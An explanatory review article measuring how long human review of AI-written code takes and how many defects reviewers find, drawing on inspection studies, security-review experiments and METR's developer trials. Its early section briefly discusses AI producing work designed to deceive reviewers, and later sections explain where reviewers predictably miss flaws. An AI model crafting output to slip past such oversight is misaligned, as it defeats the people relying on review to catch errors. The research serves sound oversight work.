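# Measured cost and accuracy of human review of AI-generated code and documents

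## What does it mean for checking to be cheaper than producing?

In human review of AI output, a person reads, tests and judges an AI system's work before anyone relies on it. The work may be computer code, a medical note, a translation, a legal filing or an office report. For code, the draft may come from a *coding assistant*, which suggests code while a person writes, or a *coding agent*, which carries out a programming task largely by itself and submits the result. People who use such tools are usually told to check the output. This advice assumes that judging the work takes less effort than making it, so a person can use it safely and profitably. If that is wrong, users may spend the time they saved on checking, or skip the checking and keep the errors.

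The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, lists some tasks that are easier to check than to do and others that are not. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and moments to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to verify as to do. Wei says the same of some data-processing programs, because following another person's code can take as much work as writing your own. Fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. Wei timed none of these tasks, so his list shows little more than that the relative effort varies by task.

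Jan Leike's *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) gives rough estimates to support the view that checking takes less work than producing. A paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes perhaps 1,000 hours or more to write, while four reviewers spend three hours each judging it, or 12 hours in total. Separate committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. That figure offers less support than it seems to, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on about 62% of them, and deciding whether to accept a paper is very different from finding its mistakes.

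The claim has higher stakes in AI safety, because people who cannot check an AI's work have to trust the AI. Leike's essay defends a plan to have AI do much of alignment research (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend) while humans evaluate the results. He concedes that work built to deceive may be much harder to evaluate, and that if a reviewer dare not run a suspicious program, rewriting it could be easier than finding the hidden flaw. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *AGI Ruin* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2022), argues that the plan cannot work for the outputs that would matter most, because if people can foresee every effect of what an AI proposes, the AI is weaker than they are in that domain. John Wentworth, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, expects delegated work to turn out bad in ways the buyer never notices, because the buyer does not know what to look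 at. Measurements on ordinary code and documents cannot settle a dispute about superhuman systems, but they cover what should be the easier case, where the work is of familiar difficulty and usually nobody is trying to fool the reviewer.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) raises an economic concern. In its model, computing power and accumulated knowledge lower the cost of automating a task, while scarce experts and slow feedback raise the cost of checking the result. Firms respond by deploying unchecked work because waiting for checks is expensive. The model is theoretical, and whether the two costs actually diverge needs to be measured.

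### What a reviewer does

A program is text, often spread across thousands of files. A team keeps one shared version, called the main code, and builds the product from it. Someone who wants to change the main code edits a separate copy and then opens a *pull request*, a set of code changes submitted for review before it joins the main code. The reviewer is like an editor who receives tracked changes to one chapter of a very long book, where a new sentence in chapter 3 may make a statement in chapter 20 false.

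Many teams keep their code on GitHub, where they propose changes through pull requests. GitHub's *Pull requests* page lists the parts of a pull request as a description of the change, a discussion, a history of the edits and the results of automated tests. The reviewer can comment on particular lines. According to GitHub's *Pull request reviews*, the reviewer then chooses to comment, approve or request changes. A team can require an approval before anyone merges the change into the main code.

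Suppose an online shop wants to give 10% off orders above $50, and an agent submits a 15-line change. The reviewer first has to understand the request, such as whether the $50 includes delivery. They then read the 15 lines and any older code those lines touch, run the tests, and perhaps place a trial order. They also have to judge whether the result is acceptable, because the code may do exactly what the request said and still let a customer combine the discount with a voucher. Finally, somebody has to fix any problems or explain them well enough for the agent to try again. A study that times only the reading will underestimate how long checking takes.

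Understanding the code is the easiest part of a review to skip. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis argues that writing enforces some understanding, because programmers who don't understand unfamiliar code generally fail to change it successfully. A reviewer, however, can approve an AI change that has passed the automated tests while sincerely but mistakenly believing they understand it. Spinellis also cites *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it needs, and notes that language models produce faulty code that looks plausible. The paper draws on general psychology and reports no experiment on reviewers, but its argument gives reason to doubt that reviewing AI code takes the same effort as reviewing a colleague's.

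*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) breaks the checking of a scientific paper into finding its central claims, locating the evidence for each, recovering unstated assumptions, testing whether the evidence supports the claims, and judging the methods. The author structures the argument once, but every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it. An AI draft can therefore save its author time and still increase the total time people spend on it. If it saves the author two hours but takes each of ten readers an extra 15 minutes, the total rises by half an hour.

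### Time, and what the time buys

*Hands-on review time* is the minutes a person spends reading, testing and judging a piece of work. *Elapsed review time* runs from submission to decision and includes the waiting. If a programmer submits a change at 4 p.m. on Monday, and a colleague opens it at 10 a.m. on Wednesday and approves it 20 minutes later, the hands-on time is 20 minutes and the elapsed time is more than 42 hours. Software logs elapsed time automatically. Measuring hands-on time requires a stopwatch, a screen recording or the reviewer's own estimate, so it is measured less often, but it is the measure needed to test whether checking takes less effort than producing.

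The *review ratio* is hands-on review time divided by the time a person would need to produce the same work. A ratio below 1 means that checking the work took less time than producing it would have. Leike's conference figures give a ratio of about 0.012.

A ratio is nearly useless on its own. In an invented example, a change takes 60 minutes to write and contains ten defects, and two people review it separately. A reviewer's *detection rate* is the share of the defects in the change that the reviewer finds.

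| | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-on review time | 10 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Review ratio | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Defects found, out of ten | 3 | 8 |
| Detection rate | 30% | 80% |

Both reviewers spent less time checking the code than it took to write. The first left seven defects in it, which may be fine for a throwaway prototype. For software that moves money, a team might insist on finding nine defects out of ten. Neither review met that standard, and the table doesn't show how long a review that did would take. But the time per defect was rising. The first three defects took a little over three minutes each, and the second reviewer's additional five took eight minutes each. If the ninth took more than ten minutes, checking would take longer than writing. The claim that checking is cheaper therefore has no meaning until somebody sets the detection rate that the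 work requires.

If each defect takes five minutes to repair, the second reviewer's total rises to 90 minutes, more than the hour needed to write the change. Using the AI draft may still have been the better choice, because a change written by a person also has defects and needs review. A fair comparison holds final quality equal, and the break-even point then depends on how good the drafts are.

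A reviewer can reach a perfect detection rate by objecting to everything, so we also need to count *false alarms*, which are objections to things that are correct. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) gives an extreme example. It tested 12 AI models as reviewers of chip designs written in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. Each model saw one design at a time and had to say whether it was correct or faulty. GPT-4.1 missed only 1.8% of the faulty designs, but it also rejected 58.8% of the correct ones. The cost of checking includes the time someone must spend investigating each of those rejections.

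### Natural and planted defects

To compute a detection rate one has to know how many defects were there, and in ordinary work nobody does.

A *natural defect* is an error that arose in ordinary work and is known only if someone later finds it. An *escaped defect* is one that passed review and was found afterwards. Suppose a reviewer finds six defects in a change and users report two more over the following year. The apparent detection rate is six out of eight, or 75%. But if another four defects are in a part of the program that nobody has used yet, the true rate is six out of twelve, or 50%. The number of escaped defects is therefore a lower bound on the number reviewers missed, and a detection rate based only on known defects is an upper bound on the true rate. Waiting longer tightens these bounds, but there may always be defects that nobody has found.

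Experimenters get around this with *planted defects*, errors they insert themselves so that they know what there is to find. The total is then known, or nearly so. Mahmud had to discard six designs that were meant to be faulty but worked correctly, and those six had accounted for half of the apparent misses. It is still unclear whether planted errors resemble real ones.

In Mahmud's data, the 12 models together missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%), which were mistakes by AI code generators, and 9 of 504 planted bugs (1.8%) in the same 42 designs. Mahmud suggests that the real bugs are harder to spot because they sit inside code generated to look right, whereas a planted bug, such as a swapped operator, changes one visible symbol. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) found a similar pattern with fuzzers, tools that feed a program varied inputs until something breaks. The fuzzers found planted bugs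 significantly faster than real ones, partly because the software that inserts the bugs puts them along paths it already knows how to reach.

*Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, an older study by Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), found the reverse. They took a European Space Agency program with 38 real faults and seven small programs in which people had planted faults by hand, aiming for realism. They also used software to generate simple faults in all eight programs, as a common yardstick. Then they drew 5,000 random sets of tests per program and counted the faults each set caught. The machine-made faults behaved much like the real ones, and the hand-planted ones were harder to detect. All the real faults came from a single program, so the result is suggestive at best, but it rules out a simple rule that planted faults are easy to detect. The difficulty seems to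 depend a great deal on who plants the fault and how.

None of these three studies used human reviewers, who may also miss more defects when defects are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people search images for a target, as a radiologist or a baggage screener does. Making targets rare, with no other change, has raised the share that people miss from about 10% to 30–40%. Searchers become more willing to answer that no target is there. An experiment with ten errors in two pages of code may therefore overstate how well reviewers do in a working week when most changes are fine. It is unclear how far this applies to code review, because code is not an image and because, in several of the tasks reviewed, the effect appeared only when people learned after each trial whether they had been right. Code reviewers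 seldom get that feedback.

### Work that a machine can check

Some checking takes almost no human time. A *test suite* is a collection of small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. For the shop's discount, one test might confirm that a $60 order costs $54. Once good tests exist, as Wei notes, anyone can check any number of proposed solutions quickly, so effort spent beforehand makes every later check faster. But tests can reveal problems only in the cases somebody thought to include. If nobody wrote a test for vouchers, the code can pass every test and still apply the double discount.

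For a formal proof, the programmer states in a mathematical language what the code must do, and a proof-checking program confirms, step by step, that the code does it for every possible input. No human has to read the proof, but someone has to make sure that the statement captures what people wanted. A commenter on Wentworth's essay argued that writing such a statement takes at least as much work as writing the code.

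Most reviewing still needs judgement, and reviewers' judgements can differ widely from test results. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the AI evaluation organisation METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide what enters an open-source project, to judge 296 AI pull requests without telling them who or what had written each one. Most of the pull requests had passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software problems. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of those that passed, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. Some of the rejected pull requests had poor style, while others broke code elsewhere or failed to fix the problem. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had a single attempt each, so newer ones may well do better.

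METR also slipped in 47 human changes that the same projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, but rated about 85% as at least four-fifths of the way to acceptable, so much of the disagreement concerned finishing touches. These rejections make it hard to score a reviewer, because rejecting a human change is a false alarm only if the original decision to merge it was right, which tests can't determine.

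## How fast and how accurate was code review before AI wrote the code?

Reviewers also miss defects in human-written code, so a detection rate for AI-written code means little without a comparable rate for human-written code. Since the 1970s, researchers studying review of human-written code have usually counted the defects and often the hours spent on review. They seldom recorded how long the code had taken to write, so the ratio of review time to writing time is the hardest figure to recover.

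### Formal inspection

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes *formal inspection*, a five-step procedure that IBM used, in which a small team reads a whole program before anyone tests it. Fagan recommended four people: a moderator (preferably from another project), the program's designer, the programmer who wrote the code, and someone who would test it.

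1. **Overview.** The team learns what the program should do and how the design works. Fagan considered this step unnecessary for code inspections.
2. **Preparation.** Each member studies the material alone, with a list of the kinds of error that recent inspections found most often.
3. **Inspection.** The team meets, and one member, usually the programmer, paraphrases the work aloud, covering every piece of logic and every branch. The others interrupt when they see an error. The moderator writes it down and the team moves on, because the meeting is for finding errors and not for solving them.
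4. **Rework.** The programmer fixes the errors.
5. **Follow-up.** The moderator confirms that every problem has a fix. If more than 5% of the material has changed, the team inspects all of it again.

Inspections were slow. For systems software, such as operating system components, Fagan advised managers to plan on 125 lines of code per hour for preparation and 150 per hour for the meeting. At those speeds, 1,000 lines take each person almost 15 hours, so a team of four needs about 59 person-hours for preparation and meetings, plus another 16 for fixes. Fagan also limited meetings to two hours, because most teams found fewer errors after that until they took a break from inspecting.

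Inspections of business software went four to six times faster, and the figures from one business project allow a rough estimate of review time relative to the rest of the work. At the insurer Aetna, two programmers developed a program of 4,439 lines, and three to five people inspected the design and then the code. The project took 46.5 programmer-days including the inspection meetings, against a forecast of 62. If four people attended and worked eight-hour days, Fagan's reading speeds imply that they spent about 13 person-days preparing for and holding the two inspections, or between a third and two-fifths of the time spent on everything else. With three people the ratio would be about a quarter, and with five about a half. So even this laborious checking took less time than producing the program on this project.

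Inspections also seem to have caught most errors. The Aetna inspections found 38 errors per 1,000 lines, the programmers' own tests found another eight, and nobody found any more in acceptance testing or six months of use. That gives a detection rate of at most 82%. In a systems project, inspections found about two-thirds of the errors reported during development. Both figures combine design and code inspections, so reading the code alone would have caught fewer errors.

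Fagan was promoting the method and warned that the results might not hold elsewhere. But his paper also reports a case where more checking didn't save time. In a study of part of a large operating system, inspecting the design saved a net 94 programmer-hours per 1,000 lines, because the team avoided longer repairs later. Inspecting the code saved another 51. A third inspection, after the programmers had tested their own work, took 20 hours more than it saved.

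### What the controlled experiments counted

Experimenters can measure detection rates more reliably than companies can, because they can give many people the same faulty program. In *A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections*, Myers (1978) had 59 highly experienced professionals look for errors in a small program, using seven methods. Groups who read the code found about as many errors as people who tested it on a computer. Pairs who worked separately and then combined their findings were the most cost-effective. Individuals varied enormously in how many errors they found.

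The fullest early data come from Basili and Selby's *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (1985, published in a journal in 1987). The study tested 42 advanced students at the University of Maryland and 32 professionals from NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation. The professionals wrote ground software for satellites and had ten years' experience on average. The four programs in the study had 34 known defects, and most of these occurred naturally, which largely avoids the concern that planted defects are unrealistic.

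Each person used three methods, each on a different program. In *code reading*, the method closest to review, people worked out what each small piece of the program did, combined those into an account of the whole, and compared that with the specification. In *functional testing*, they chose inputs from the specification and ran the program without seeing its code. In *structural testing*, they saw the code and chose inputs that would make every statement run. The code had no comments, which made it harder to read than usual.

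The professionals found 49.8% of the defects. Their results depended heavily on the program, as these averages over all three methods show.

| Program | Lines | Defects present | Defects found | Detection rate | Found per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List utilities | 147 | 7 | 5.2 | 75% | 3.7 |
| Text formatter | 169 | 9 | 4.2 | 47% | 2.2 |
| Bibliography database | 365 | 12 | 3.4 | 28% | 1.1 |

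The professionals found the most defects by reading code. Readers found 5.1 defects per program, functional testers 4.5 and structural testers 3.3. Basili and Selby report that the share of defects readers found was 16 percentage points higher than the average for the other two methods, which implies that readers found about 60% of the defects. Readers were also faster, finding 3.3 defects an hour against 1.8 for either kind of testing. This surprised the professionals, who mostly used functional testing and believed it was the most effective.

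By their own estimates, the professionals spent an average of 2.75 hours on each program, or a little over 80 lines an hour. A member of one of Fagan's systems teams covered about 68 lines an hour, counting both preparation and the meeting. The two figures come from different procedures and different ways of counting lines, but they suggest that a person who is really trying to find the defects in unfamiliar code reviews roughly 70 or 80 lines an hour.

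Some professionals found none of the defects in a program and others found all of them, and the rate ranged from zero to 14 defects an hour. Those extremes mix easy programs with hard ones, so they exaggerate the differences between people. Experience explained only a little of the variation. The most senior group, who averaged 15 years of experience, found 5.0 defects per program, and the most junior, with about six years, found 3.9.

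The professionals also overestimated how many defects they had found. After each session, their average estimate was 75%, when the true figure was about 50%. Code readers' estimates correlated best with their actual performance, while functional testers' estimates did not correlate with theirs at all. Reviewers who stop when the work feels finished may therefore leave many defects unfound.

Running the program also required careful checking. When the professionals' own tests made a defect visible in the output, they reported it only about 70% of the time. The rest of the time, they thought the program was behaving correctly.

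Later experiments did not reproduce the advantage of reading over testing. Vallespir, Moreno and colleagues compared Basili and Selby's study with several successors, all of which used students and small programs, in *Towards a Framework to Compare Formal Experiments that Evaluate Testing Techniques*. In 1995, Kamsties and Lott concluded that code reading and the two kinds of testing could be equally effective if time didn't matter. Juristo and Vegas ran two experiments in 2001, and in the second, code reading did worse than both kinds of testing on every type of defect. Careful readers of short programs can miss around half of the defects, and whether testers would have done better depends on the program and the people.

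### Looking for security flaws

Security flaws are a harder test of review, because flawed code may do everything its users want until somebody attacks it. Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, hired 30 developers to review a web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None of them found all seven. This result alone is weak evidence, because each developer could have found anywhere from none to six.

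In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues planted two specific flaws in code to measure how often reviewers caught them. They recruited 146 people online, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience. Each reviewed a Java change of about 140 lines for a system that manages employees' vacations. The instructions said the study was about improving code review and did not mention security.

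Both versions of the change failed to check user input, so part of the task was the same for every reviewer. One version inserted the user's text directly into a database command, which let an attacker add commands of their own. This is *SQL injection*, a textbook attack. The other version let employees buy extra vacation days without checking that the number was positive, so an employee who bought minus five days would receive money.

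Of the 80 people who reviewed code with the SQL injection, 52 found it (65%). Of the 66 who reviewed code with the unchecked quantity, 14 found it (21%). The second flaw takes no specialist knowledge to understand, and a reviewer can find it by asking what happens if the quantity is negative, but it doesn't match a well-known pattern.

Braz and colleagues had also planted an ordinary bug in both versions to check whether reviewers were making an effort. About 52% found it, close to Basili and Selby's figure from 36 years earlier. Those who found it were no more or less likely to find the security flaw, which suggests that one defect did not distract them from the other. These rates may be a little higher than real teams would achieve, because the researchers excluded anyone who skipped or skimmed the review.

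Some reviewers had the knowledge but weren't thinking about security. Braz and colleagues told those who had missed the flaw that the change contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let them look again. Another 13 people then found the SQL injection, raising the total to 81%, but only seven more found the unchecked quantity, raising that total to 32%. In a separate survey of roughly 180 developers by Braz and Bacchelli (2022), only nine mentioned security when asked what they focus on in review. When asked about security directly, 111 said they always consider it.

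### From inspections to pull requests

Few teams now hold Fagan's inspection meetings. A reviewer usually reads a pull request alone, when it suits them, and comments in a tool. One reason is that later research found that people discovered most defects while preparing alone, not in the meeting as Fagan had thought. Scheduling four or five busy people for a meeting also delayed projects.

Sadowski and colleagues (2018) found that most changes at Google were small, one reviewer was normally enough, and a typical change got through review within hours. Those hours are elapsed time, so they don't measure how long the reviewer spent reading.

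At Fagan's speeds for systems code, a team of four would need almost six person-hours to inspect a 100-line change. A single reviewer who spends 15 minutes on it uses about 4% of that labour, but would probably find fewer defects. Fagan's 82% applies to inspections, so it is not evidence of how well 15-minute reviews work.

Lightweight review also makes code easier to maintain. Beller and colleagues (2014) classified the changes that programmers made in response to review. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 15% of those changes altered what the program did, and the rest concerned maintainability matters such as structure and documentation. The 15% is a share of the changes made, not of the functional defects present, and nobody knows how many of those defects reviewers missed. Even a perfect reviewer would comment mostly on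 names if a change had one bug and ten badly named variables.

A review ratio for ordinary pull requests is difficult to interpret because reviewers divide their time between finding bugs, keeping the code readable, and learning what colleagues are doing. A team that cares only about bugs could perhaps find the same number in less time, or more in the same time.

### What changes the detection rate

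There is little evidence that reading code more slowly finds more defects. Basili and Selby found no relationship between the hours a person spent on a program and the number of defects they found. This doesn't show that extra time is useless, because nobody assigned people to read quickly or slowly, and a slow reader may be either careful or confused. Where people look may matter more than how long they spend overall. Khojah and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study by Chandrika and colleagues in which longer looks at the faulty code were associated with finding more bugs. But the cause could run the other way, since people probably look longer at a line once they suspect it has a bug.

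Much of the practical advice about speed and size comes from a study of reviews at Cisco, which recommends small changes and unhurried reading. The advice is sensible and agrees with Fagan's two-hour limit, which allows for about 300 lines per meeting at 150 lines an hour. The study should carry less weight than a controlled experiment, because it observed ordinary work at one company, where reviewers may treat easy and hard changes differently, and because its publisher, SmartBear, sells code-review software.

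Program length probably explains some of the variation in Basili and Selby's table, where the longest program had by far the lowest detection rate. The type of defect also mattered. The list utilities and the text formatter were almost the same length, but people found 75% of the defects in the list utilities and 47% in the text formatter. This was partly because three of the seven defects in the list utilities appeared when a list had exactly one item, so a person who noticed one of them had a strong hint about the other two. In the database, some defects appeared only with unusual inputs, such as a keyword longer than 12 characters.

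Reviewers pay more attention to some files in a large change than to others. Review tools show files in a fixed order, often alphabetical, and Fregnan and colleagues (2022) found that files near the top received more comments. They also planted two defects in different files and swapped the order of the files. One defect was harder to find when its file came last, but position made no difference for the other. A file's name can therefore affect whether reviewers find a defect in it, a problem they can easily avoid by starting with the riskiest file.

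Fagan's inspection checklists included questions such as whether the code tests the correct condition and whether it passes all the required values to another part of the program. He introduced them along with the roles, training and meetings, so we can't tell how much they contributed to the 82%. Braz and colleagues' warning is a cleaner test of a related idea, because it amounts to a checklist with a single vague item. It raised detection of the SQL injection by 16 percentage points and of the unchecked quantity by 11. Some of this gain might have come from reading the code twice, since no group looked again without a warning. But nobody found the ordinary bug on the second look, so rereading alone may not have done much. A prompt seems to help people use knowledge they already have, and to help much less when they don't know what the problem would look like.

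Adding a second reviewer is in principle the most dependable way to improve code review, and also the most expensive. If each reviewer finds half the defects and their misses are statistically independent, two reviewers together find 75% and three find 87.5%. Each added reviewer spends the same hours but finds half as many new defects as the one before. Myers's results for pairs suggest that a second reviewer can be worth paying for. The actual gain depends on whether the second reviewer notices defects that the first misses.

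### Estimating what both reviewers missed

When two people review the same code without consulting each other, comparing their findings also gives an estimate of how many defects are left. Biologists use the same method, called *capture-recapture*, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, tag and release them, and see what share of a second catch has tags.

Suppose reviewer A finds 12 defects, reviewer B finds 10, and six appear on both lists. B found six of A's 12, so B's detection rate seems to be about 50%. If B's 10 defects are half of the total, there are 20. In general:

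$$\text{estimated total} = \frac{\text{found by A} \times \text{found by B}}{\text{found by both}} = \frac{12 \times 10}{6} = 20$$

Together the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different defects, which leaves about four of the estimated 20 that neither found. The estimate is rough when the numbers are this small. With five shared defects instead of six, the estimated total would have been 24, and with seven, about 17. Before estimating, the team must remove false alarms and decide when two differently worded comments describe the same defect.

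The method assumes that every defect is equally easy to find and that A finding a defect doesn't change the chance that B finds it. The second assumption fails if the reviewers divide the work. If A concentrates on the first half of the code and B on the second, their lists will hardly overlap and the estimate will be far too high. In ordinary reviews the estimate is more likely to be too low, because defects that are hard for A to find are usually hard for B too.

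The detection rates from Braz and colleagues show how much this can matter. If a program had ten flaws as easy to find as the SQL injection and ten as hard as the unchecked quantity, two reviewers would each find between eight and nine on average, with between four and five on both lists. The formula would give a total of about 16, when the true number is 20. The reviewers would believe that about three flaws remained when more than seven did.

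Blind spots that both reviewers share can make the estimate too low by any amount. If the code in the first example had ten more defects that neither A nor B could recognise, perhaps because both misunderstood the same requirement, their lists would still contain 12 and 10 defects with six in common, and the estimate would still be 20. The true total would be 30, with 14 defects left in the code instead of four. A reviewer with different training would be more useful here than a third colleague who had learned the system from the same people.

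## How long does a developer take to check AI-written code compared with writing it?

The best-known studies of AI coding don't directly compare the time it takes to check AI-written code with the time it takes to write it. Some measure how long a whole task takes with AI, and others measure how long people look at the code, but none also times a person writing the same code by hand. They do show that a task can take longer with AI even when checking is a small part of it.

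### METR's trial

The most careful measurement comes from a trial that METR ran in the first half of 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). In the trial, 16 developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects that averaged 1.1 million lines of code. They had an average of five years' experience with those projects.

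Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, models now far behind the best available. Because the developers described the tasks before the coin flip, they couldn't make AI look productive by choosing different work or splitting one job into several.

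Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39%, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain. Twelve of the 16 developers were slower with AI. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed AI had cut it by 20%.

The 19% comes from a regression that adjusts for how hard each task was:

$$\log T_i = \alpha + \beta \, \text{AI}_i + \delta \log \hat{T}_i + \varepsilon_i$$

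Here $T_i$ is the time that task $i$ took, $\text{AI}_i$ is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, $\hat{T}_i$ is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. The effect of AI is $e^{\beta} - 1$, so a $\beta$ of about 0.17 means 19% more time. Without the adjustment for forecasts, the average times differ by 34%, partly because the coin flips happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group.

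The developers reported their own times, and the lengths of their screen recordings gave almost the same slowdown for the same tasks (25%, against 24% from the reported times). Although they badly misjudged the benefit of AI, they could apparently time a task well enough and were wrong only about how long a task done with AI would have taken without it, or vice versa.

The quality of the finished work also seems to have been similar. After a colleague reviewed the pull request, developers spent an average of 15 minutes on fixes when they were allowed to use AI and nine minutes when they weren't, a difference that could be due to chance. Nobody timed the colleague's review. If AI-assisted pull requests took longer to review, the 19% understates the total extra time.

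### How much of the extra time was review?

Becker and colleagues labelled what developers were doing in 143 hours of screen recordings, in steps of about ten seconds. In the 44 usable recordings of tasks where developers could use AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and about 4% waiting for it. They also spent time writing prompts. Compared with when they worked without AI, they were idle for somewhat more of the time and spent a smaller share of it writing code and looking things up. Newman (2025), in *Not So Fast*, concludes from the same recordings that prompting, waiting and reviewing took more time than using AI saved.

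Review was a large part of the slowdown but probably not all of it. A task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take 119 minutes with it, and 9% of that time, about 11 minutes, would be spent on review. That is a little over half of the extra 19 minutes. If review took no time, the task would still take about 8% longer than it did without AI.

This estimate is rough because METR's interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. If the true slowdown was 2%, review took more time than the whole slowdown, and if it was 39%, review accounts for about a third of it. The recordings are also an imperfect sample. Newman reports that many of the tasks with the largest slowdowns are missing from them, partly because short videos were cheaper to label. The 9% figure may also understate the total time spent checking, because testing and debugging had a separate label that may include time developers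 spent running the AI's code to see whether it worked.

The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the suggestions that Cursor generated. If rejected suggestions took as long to read as accepted ones, more than half of the reading time went on code that the developers threw away. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before undoing all the changes and writing the solution himself. Seventy-five percent of the developers said they read every line the AI wrote, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to the code they accepted.

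Review took 11 minutes, but nobody knows how long the developer would have needed to write the AI's part of the code by hand. The recordings are consistent with 50 minutes, which would make the ratio of review time to writing time about 0.2, and with 20 minutes, which would make it just over 0.5. Dividing the review time by the 100 minutes the whole task would have taken by hand gives 0.11, which is wrong because AI wrote only part of the code.

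The review ratio also depends on who does the checking, and the same suggestion could have a high ratio for an expert and a low one for a newcomer. The slowdown was larger on tasks familiar to the developer, probably because experts write familiar code quickly, which leaves little time for AI to save. But a developer using a feature of the version-control system Git for the first time estimated that the work would have taken three hours longer without AI.

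But newcomers may seem to save time partly because they miss more errors. One developer described the AI deleting a line that the program needed to keep working with older versions. Someone new to the project wouldn't know the line was needed, and could approve the deletion in seconds.

### Why the follow-up trial was unreliable

METR started a second trial in August 2025, as developers were moving to coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. This time AI seemed to help. Returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval 38% less to 9% more) and new recruits took 4% less (interval 15% less to 9% more), but both intervals include no effect. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated that AI saved 6% of developers'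 time overall and 12% on tasks where they had expected it to help substantially.

METR considers these data unreliable, mainly because more developers than before refused to take part if it meant doing half of their work without AI. Of those who did take part, between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them by hand. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to accept the restriction.

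Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take two hours each by hand and two that take 20 hours each. AI saves 5% on the small tasks and cuts each large one to two hours. All ten would take 56 hours by hand and about 19 with AI, a saving of two-thirds. If the developer submitted only the eight small tasks, the trial would measure a saving of 5%. METR argues that the bias is limited because it affects only a minority of developers and tasks. That is somewhat reassuring, but a minority of tasks can account for most of the time saved.

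Agents also made it harder to tell how long a task took. Suppose a developer gives an agent a job, works on something else for 40 minutes and then spends ten minutes reading the result. The job took ten minutes of the developer's time plus the time spent writing the instructions, but the developer might record 50 minutes on a timesheet. With several agents running at once, the developer has to divide the day among overlapping jobs from memory. Working in parallel therefore obscures the ten minutes of review time, which is the figure needed to calculate a review ratio.

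Based on conversations with participants, METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data very weak evidence of how much more. The published estimates cover total task time, so they don't show whether developers were spending a larger share of that time on review.

### Does code take longer to review if people think AI wrote it?

AI-written code might take longer to check because it is harder to follow, or because reviewers trust it less. Khojah and colleagues isolated the effect of reviewers' beliefs by giving them human-written code and telling them that AI had written some of it.

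Researchers recruited 32 practitioners from 20 organisations, most of them software developers. Each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes per file. The code came from two open-source projects and dated from before October 2021, so that no modern AI tool could have written it. In two of the four files, a label attributed one or two passages to a fictional tool called CodeForgeAI. The researchers rotated the labels so that some people saw a passage with the label and others saw it without.

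Eye tracking showed that people looked longer at labelled code, especially when it was complex. On one six-line passage, the label added about five seconds to an average of 15. On a 25-line passage, it added about 15 seconds, or 60%, the largest increase for any of the seven passages. Very short passages showed little difference. These figures cover only the time spent looking at a passage, which is less than the full time spent on a review.

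The eye jumps were about the same length with and without the label. Short jumps usually mean close reading and long ones skimming, so the researchers concluded that people spent more time on the labelled code without reviewing it more thoroughly. I am less certain, because someone who looks at one line for longer may be thinking harder about it.

 

The study doesn't show which interpretation is right. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in every file, but they told participants that they would not assess performance, and they didn't count how many faults anyone found. The extra seconds may have helped participants find more faults, or they may have made no difference.

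The interviews suggest some reasons for the extra time. One game developer said that strangely complex code from a colleague probably has a reason behind it, whereas the same code from an AI just looks strange. The label also gave participants more to check, because it included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Of the 32 participants, 14 used the prompt in their review, and some went back and forth between the prompt and the code to see whether they matched. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the extra time came from distrust of AI and how much from comparing the code with the prompt.

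### What developers say about their review time

Surveys reach far more people than trials, but they depend on people's impressions of their own time. The developers in METR's first trial misjudged AI's effect on theirs by almost 40 percentage points. In a later survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent believed AI made them three times as fast. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier error, reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them, and judged that both had overstated their gains.

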